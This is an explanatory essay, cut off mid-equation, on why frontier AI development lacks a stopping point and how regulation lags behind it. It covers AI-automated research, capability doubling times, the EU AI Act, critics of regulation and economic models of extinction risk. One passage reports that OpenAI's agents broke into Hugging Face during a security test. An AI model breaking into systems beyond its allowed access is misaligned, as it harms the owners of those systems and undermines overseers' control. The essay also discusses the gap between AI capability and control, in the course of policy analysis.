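# Governing AI development that has no natural stopping point

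## How frontier AI is developed and why it has no finish line

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies lead this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each uses its current models to help build the next ones. Governments usually control a hazardous technology by examining the finished product before it reaches the public. That method works poorly for frontier AI because there is no agreed level of capability at which development is finished.

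### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

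In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes frontier AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model's network, but they cannot fully explain how the whole network behaves. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A bridge engineer works towards a specification and can tell when the bridge meets it, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do after pretraining it.

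Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the output patterns that led to success. In the variant behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, a program checks each answer automatically (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Reinforcement learning works best where such a check exists, and Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure.

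Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, including any reasoning it does before it answers. More inference compute can help the same model solve harder problems, so a model's capability depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend. An agent is a model connected to tools. It can run code or operate a computer, observe the result, decide on the next step, and pass work to other agents.

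A company may deploy a model internally, meaning that it uses the model itself, long before releasing it to outsiders or without ever releasing it. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with staff of frontier companies and outside experts. They write that researchers often start working with new models before the public can, and that much of this work goes into building better models.

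### How much AI research AI systems now do

Toner and colleagues divide AI research roughly into engineering and scientific tasks. Engineering tasks include writing experiment code, watching the run for crashes and fixing bugs. Scientific tasks include forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. AI systems took over engineering work first.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue that research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the mid-1960s and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that people often use the term only for the case in which no human takes part, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to call that case "full" recursive self-improvement. No company has reached full recursive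 self-improvement.

The partial form is well advanced. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind's agents control part of the computing resources that go into the next generations of its Gemini models.

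Writing code is the easier half of AI research to automate; it is less clear whether AI systems can also exercise research judgement, and experiments have given mixed results. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

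In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The second result is probably more informative about whether models could replace a good researcher.

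Agents did worse in a study that Salvaggio describes. Researchers gave them the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and had the human researchers grade their work. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not act on feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is compatible with Anthropic's 97%, because Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve, whereas agents given the NeurIPS questions had to decide what evidence would count as an answer.

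People also still direct ordinary work at OpenAI by setting priorities and judging results. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research literature, Wen (2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Wen does not find that studies have established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

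AI development inside the companies is nonetheless speeding up. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, and its central estimate is that models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

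### Four senses of "no natural stopping point"

The phrase covers four separate claims: that there is no finished product, no agreed goal, no known ceiling on capability and no commercial or military incentive to stop. They do not stand or fall together. (The word "open-endedness" also names a research field that studies systems which keep producing novelty, and that is a different matter.)

Frontier AI development has no finished product. By contrast, a drug company seeks approval for a particular substance for stated uses, a reactor vendor for a design, and an aircraft maker for a type. Each applicant can complete its product, and the regulator can test it against requirements and approve it. Manufacturers do modify approved products, and a significant change to an aircraft type or a new use for a drug requires further review, but the regulator still knows what it approved.

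A developer can freeze a model too, by fixing its parameters, and a tester can examine that version. But the frozen model may do more next year with better tools or more inference compute, so approval would cover less than it seems to. Unlike an approved drug, a model can also help make its successor. Companies use models to write training code, filter training data and grade answers. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models. Judging a single model therefore leaves open most of what a regulator would want to know about the development programme around it.

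Developers also don't share a goal at which they would stop. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses AGI to mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. The study examines the passage from AGI to superintelligence, and so treats human-level AI as a point along the way.

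Reaching OpenAI's own targets would also make it better able to continue developing AI. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

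It can be hard to tell whether a company's models have crossed even a threshold the company set for itself. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

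AI capability has no known ceiling, though one may exist. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Developers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, run it faster and let its copies share experience directly. There is a theoretical upper bound, an idealised agent called AIXI that maximises average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approximate it from below, so developers cannot reach this bound and stop there.

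Incentives also keep development going. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Revenue pays for more compute, which is used to build better models. Rivalry between states also drives development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supports slowing down, yet holds that not building the technology would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. This argument continues to apply as models improve, because each advance in defence also raises the capability of the AI an attacker might use.

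A company can have good reason to stop a particular line of work, so "no incentive to stop" is not literally true, but it can still have very little reason to leave its processors idle. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, processor allocation to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while allocation to other classes of model rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

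### Whether progress could level off unaided

AI development could still hit an external limit, because chips, electricity, data and money are finite and physics constrains what any machine can do.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute" by multiplying three trends. Each year, computation per dollar has improved about 1.5 times, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is growth of roughly 11 times a year, which they round down to 10 and describe as highly uncertain.

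If investors merely stopped increasing their spending, the other two factors would still combine to give 4.5-fold growth a year. The true figure would probably be lower because, as Pachocki observes, algorithmic progress tends to follow access to compute. A shortage of money would slow development considerably without ending it. Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that funders might withdraw. At the time, frontier AI had yet to turn a substantial profit. Revenue has since multiplied, but costs have grown too, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit.

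Shortages of chips and electricity may limit development sooner. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth of connections between processors as possible constraints, along with a sudden supply shock. These constraints affect how fast developers can add compute, but they do not set a maximum level of capability, because better algorithms can get more out of the same machines.

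Researchers disagree more about whether data will limit progress. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good human-made data fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, because many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas and improvement needs variety. When a program can check the answers, its checks add information from outside the model. Salvaggio's objection is stronger where no such check exists, and Wen also names feedback quality and independent validation among the central constraints.

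The parts of research that AI does not speed up also limit how much faster the whole process can get. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI systems made 90% of research work instantaneous, research as a whole would be only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem, as human code review became the bottleneck when the volume of code grew. The limit rises only as AI systems take over the remaining tenth as well, so the evidence on their research judgement matters a great deal to forecasts.

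Physics rules out unlimited growth, but we cannot tell from physics alone when growth will slow. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises at a constant proportional rate, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. If better AI speeds up AI research, the proportional rate may itself rise with *x*. If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², for instance, *x* reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting value. Real systems meet friction long before that, and their growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where the friction will set in.

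Experts disagree about whether AI progress will stall. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it measures has departed from its trend so far, but the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. At the workshop, some participants with strong views expected rapid automation, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues add that the two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement.

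A plateau could also be temporary, as Leicht expects. Chips would keep getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, and the energy supply and the pool of trained people would keep growing. This would create an overhang, which is unused capacity for progress that builds up while something holds capability back and that developers can use quickly afterwards. If the hardware trend given above continued through a five-year plateau, each dollar would then buy about seven and a half times as much computation, and whoever found a way past the plateau could use all of it.

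## Why regulation falls behind a technology that keeps advancing

Regulators need evidence of a problem before they can write a sensible rule, and writing it takes time. The delay does little harm if the product changes little in the meantime, but frontier AI changes too quickly for that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement.

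Legal scholars call regulation's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem, a term mainly associated with Gary Marchant, who co-edited a book on it in 2011. (The recent phrase "pacing the frontier" refers instead to deliberately limiting how fast AI advances.) David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course easily, but they cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) apply this dilemma to AI and argue that developers have usually moved on by several generations before anyone formally identifies a model's failure.

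Anthropic's lobbying shows how hard it is to write detailed rules for a technology early in its development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take or how to test for them. It feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties and miss the real risks, so it backed laws that only required disclosure. Amodei now wants binding regulation and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

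Financial commitments show the late half of this problem. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and the investors who made them expected fast progress.

Frontier AI presents governments with two problems at once. The harms of last year's models are becoming known after businesses have come to rely on those models, and nobody yet knows the harms of the models now in training.

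### How far capability moves during rulemaking

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *D* days, and a rule takes *L* days from the first evidence to the day it applies. By then, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a doubling time of 105 days, it grows about 11-fold if the rule takes one year and about 37-fold if the rule takes 18 months.

Because growth during the delay is exponential, shortening the delay helps a lot. Cutting it from 18 months to nine reduces the growth from 37-fold to about sixfold. But to keep growth below twofold, the whole process would have to take less than 105 days, which few legislatures could manage outside an emergency. If AI progress sped up so that the doubling time halved, growth in a year would rise from 11-fold to about 124-fold.

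The usual source for *D* is METR's time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and plots how often an AI agent succeeds against how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

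From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on an enlarged set. The 105 days in the example falls between these two.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in 18 months | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
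| 89 days (since 2024, enlarged task set) | 17-fold | 71-fold | 5,100-fold |
| 105 days (the example) | 11-fold | 37-fold | 1,400-fold |
| 109 days (since 2024, original task set) | 10-fold | 33-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold | 35-fold |

The three-year column assumes that the trend will hold for much longer than anyone can be confident it will, but the trend is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put one year's growth between 9-fold and 15-fold. The individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

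The time horizon does not measure danger. A longer horizon for software tasks does not show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Even within software, equal multiples do not represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

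Danger also depends on what a model has access to, what safeguards surround it and how readily it will do harm. An 11-fold longer horizon might leave the danger unchanged if the new ability doesn't help an attacker, or raise it sharply if it supplies the missing step in an attack. The arithmetic shows only that rulemakers will often rely on evidence about systems much weaker than those their rules will govern.

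Gathering that evidence takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, whose horizons it had not published. It also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If measurement gets slower as models improve, *L* grows while *D* shrinks.

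### Rules that assume a fixed target

Even if legislation passed faster, it would still be unclear what regulators should examine. A frontier developer has no finished product to submit, and a model can gain abilities after approval. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) concludes that requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to work because the risks are too broad, the uses are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary of energy for science.

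Amodei nonetheless proposes a system modelled on aircraft regulation. Outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Government could then block a release or reverse it. Naming four risks partly addresses Koonin's point about breadth, and the power to reverse a release lets government act on later discoveries. But a test tied to release comes late if the company has already spent months using the model to build its successor.

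A rule that compares each model only with the one before it can also miss large cumulative changes. Suppose the law requires a full review whenever a new model scores at least 50% higher than its predecessor on some index. A developer whose models each improve by 30% never triggers a review, yet after ten such improvements the score has risen almost 14-fold. US medical-device law works in a similar way. The Food and Drug Administration clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which it may have cleared by comparison with an even older device.

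The remedy is to compare progress against a fixed point. Anthropic does this in its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. This test can detect gradual acceleration because the earlier rate stays the same.

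A threshold with a fixed baseline can still be hard to apply. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A fixed baseline also needs tests that can measure both old and new models, and METR's trouble measuring above 16 hours suggests that such tests quickly become inadequate for newer models.

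Rules can also fall behind when they are tied to one method of building AI. Several current rules use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, which was reasonable when training was the main way to improve models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now make models more capable by using more compute for inference instead, which may weaken those rules.

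### The EU AI Act

Several of these problems appear in the history of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known attempt at a comprehensive AI law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

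OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still working on the text of the AI Act. The institutions then added duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", a category the Act ties partly to training compute. The Act became law in 2024, and the general-purpose duties began to apply in August 2025. If METR's seven-month doubling time is right for the period, the best models' time horizon grew about 160-fold between the Act's proposal and August 2025.

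Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier of the new dates is more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

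The pacing problem explains the late addition of general-purpose models better than it explains the postponement. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, so much of the delay was administrative. And the legislators did manage to change course halfway through. A law passed quickly in 2021 would have left out the models that soon mattered most, and amending it might have taken just as long. (A later section deals with ways to revise rules faster.)

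### The capability-control gap

Writers on AI risk often draw the pacing problem as two curves, with capability rising steeply and control lagging below. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as an equation:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor and stop those systems. If *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>, the gap *G* widens.

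Neither capability nor control has a unit, so whether the gap between them grows or shrinks can depend on the scales chosen. Suppose someone scores capability as rising from 10 to 20 and control as rising from 5 to 9. The gap grows from 5 to 11. If the same person triples the control scale, which is just as defensible, control rises from 15 to 27 and the gap falls from −5 to −7. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this and treat the equation as conceptual shorthand. They add that putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

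Even with proper units, a widening gap would not prove danger, since the safeguards might have plenty of margin, and a constant gap might already be unsafe. A single total could also obscure a serious weakness in one area if other areas improved, so Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separate requirements for each kind of failure.

Their comparison of *times* is more useful. They compare the typical interval between consequential changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to a change. Both are in days, so an outsider could in principle measure them. A response time longer than the interval is not necessarily a failure, because existing safeguards may cover the change, or the developer may delay deployment until the response is ready. The delay becomes dangerous when developers keep deploying consequential changes that nobody has had time to assess.

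### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people *use* AI within their borders, and are already doing so. But he gives three reasons why attempts to constrain the *development* of more capable AI worldwide will fail.

Koonin's first reason is verification. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin sees no equivalent for AI, because the methods are public, the chips are on sale, anyone can copy a model's files in seconds, and a data centre training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

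Second, states follow agreements only when compliance requires little sacrifice. Koonin cites climate treaties, which have fallen far short of their goals, and repeated violations of the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The temptation to cheat would be stronger with AI because it brings military as well as economic advantage. Open societies would comply visibly while closed ones could cheat in secret, so the agreement would restrain the wrong countries.

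The third reason is that AI benefits many kinds of people. Few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers all stand to gain from better AI. Koonin doubts that any government could hold them back indefinitely.

He would still require companies operating in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He also wants investment in defences, public funding for research into how models work internally, and narrow international agreements, for instance on AI-assisted design of biological weapons. He calls regulation that slows only Western companies "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He thinks the United States should make sure it stays ahead, since capable AI will arrive anyway.

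The verification argument is weaker for the frontier than for AI in general. Koonin writes that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory, but the few companies at the frontier, one of which has $517 billion in compute agreements, depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide and slow to move. Koonin's argument gets stronger over time, however, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 90-fold in three years at the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware and algorithms. Governments might be able to monitor the frontier without being able to keep any particular capability scarce.

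*Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the two Cold War superpowers opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. The precedent shows that bitter rivals will accept intrusive checks when both expect to gain, though missiles are much easier to count than training runs. The same work supports Koonin's point that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

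The argument from AI's benefits is strongest against a permanent ban. Many people also benefit from drugs and aircraft, and governments have required approval of both for decades. A review that delays a model by three months would not permanently deny patients better diagnoses. Opponents of such a review have to show that the delay would do more harm than it prevents, or that a less careful rival would use it to get ahead.

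### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether regulation should try to keep pace with AI's capabilities. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, however fast the underlying models improve.

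If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the delay calculation uses the wrong timescale for many purposes. A law on AI in hiring needs to keep up with employers' practices, which do not change every 105 days. This argument does not depend on capabilities stalling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect fast improvement to continue, but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more to how society changes.

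They also see a growing divide between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones such as AI research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers their agents produced. METR's November update is consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

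Kapoor and Narayanan say in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its new abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release.

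Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions cause only a short delay. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations rolled back those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

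Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies wrote safer software, paid people to report flaws and fixed those flaws faster, and governments did not restrict computers. For biological attacks, the two suggest better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, so they are less likely to go out of date when a new model appears.

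Slow adoption protects hospitals and law firms from sudden change, but that protection is largely absent where AI is helping to build more AI. AI companies adopt AI very quickly, and Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code. Kapoor and his colleagues now plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research.

Resilience also depends on governments to pass laws, fund the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government has a poor record at this and has done little so far. A programme to protect hospitals against AI-assisted attacks could therefore take as long to get through Congress as a licensing law.

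## When to slow down or stop if the danger point is unknown

Nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, AI development would become catastrophic. A government that waits for proof of the danger might not get it until the catastrophe happens, but stopping too early could mean giving up large benefits for nothing. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. Most of these models concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

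### How small risks add up

Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability of catastrophe in period *t*, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving *T* periods is then

*S*<sub>T</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>)

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested that regulators could eventually limit risk directly, for example by capping existential risk at 1% per month (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). If the industry's total risk stayed at that cap, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11%, after one year and about 45% after five. If the cap applied to each company separately, three companies each running an independent risk of 1% per month would together reach about 30% in a year.

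Suppose instead that the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 2%. In general, provided that no single period brings certain catastrophe, the probability of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks *p*<sub>t</sub> have a finite sum. This is because 1 − *p* is never more than e<sup>−*p*</sup>, so *S*<sub>T</sub> is never more than e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, *S*<sub>T</sub> approaches zero.

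Even if the risk falls every year, the yearly risks can add up without limit. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, but the sum grows so slowly that the total risk after a thousand years is only about 7%. For policy, the total risk over the next few decades matters more than the total over unlimited time. A regulator who wanted to keep the total below 2% could allow a risk of 1% a month for only two months, so a monthly cap would have to tighten over time or come with a limit on the total.

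Stopping AI would not bring the total risk to zero if other dangers remained. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year from, say, nuclear war and engineered pandemics adds up to almost 10% over a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that new technology can reduce such risks by providing solutions and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it concerns technology in general and does not show whether frontier AI is now advancing faster or slower than the safest rate.

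### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simpler of his two models, the AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries an extinction risk of *δ* a year. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the probability that humanity has survived is e<sup>−*δT*</sup>. Society then switches the AI off, which ends the risk, and people keep their new standard of living forever.

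The stopping rule depends on *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for another year costs *δv*(*c*) in expected loss of life and gains *g* in consumption, both as fractions of a year's consumption. Society should therefore stop at the level of consumption *c*\* where

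*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises until it reaches *g*/*δ*, when society should stop. If growth (*g*) is 10% a year and the risk (*δ*) is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, and society should never start because *v* is already 6.

How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones represents this by *γ* in a standard formula for well-being, *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. Then *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption.

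At *γ* = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the chance of extinction would have been 4%. The answers differ because well-being can rise without limit when *γ* = 1 but can never exceed *ū* when *γ* is above 1. Jones finds the consequences of *γ* = 1 unappealing and notes that much of economics uses higher values.

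In the second model, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI, which may also improve health. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
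| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, but halving the death rate changes it greatly. This is because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk.

Under Jones's rule, society stops when it is rich enough, whatever it has learned about AI by then. In his model, the risk never changes and nobody learns anything about it. Jones acknowledges that safety work might lower the risk and make delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing was optimal in some cases where it had not been in the original.

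### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

Waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and better evidence is coming. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing permanent harm of 50. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If waiting a year means losing 1 but reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can then choose to adopt it only if it is safe, and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Waiting is better even though adopting now would be worthwhile. But if the year reveals nothing, the expected value of waiting is only 4 − 1 = 3.

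Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology of quality *Q*<sub>O</sub>, which grows at a rate *g*<sub>O</sub>, or a new one of quality *Q*<sub>N</sub>, which grows faster, at *g*<sub>N</sub>. With probability *μ*, the new technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all:

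d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

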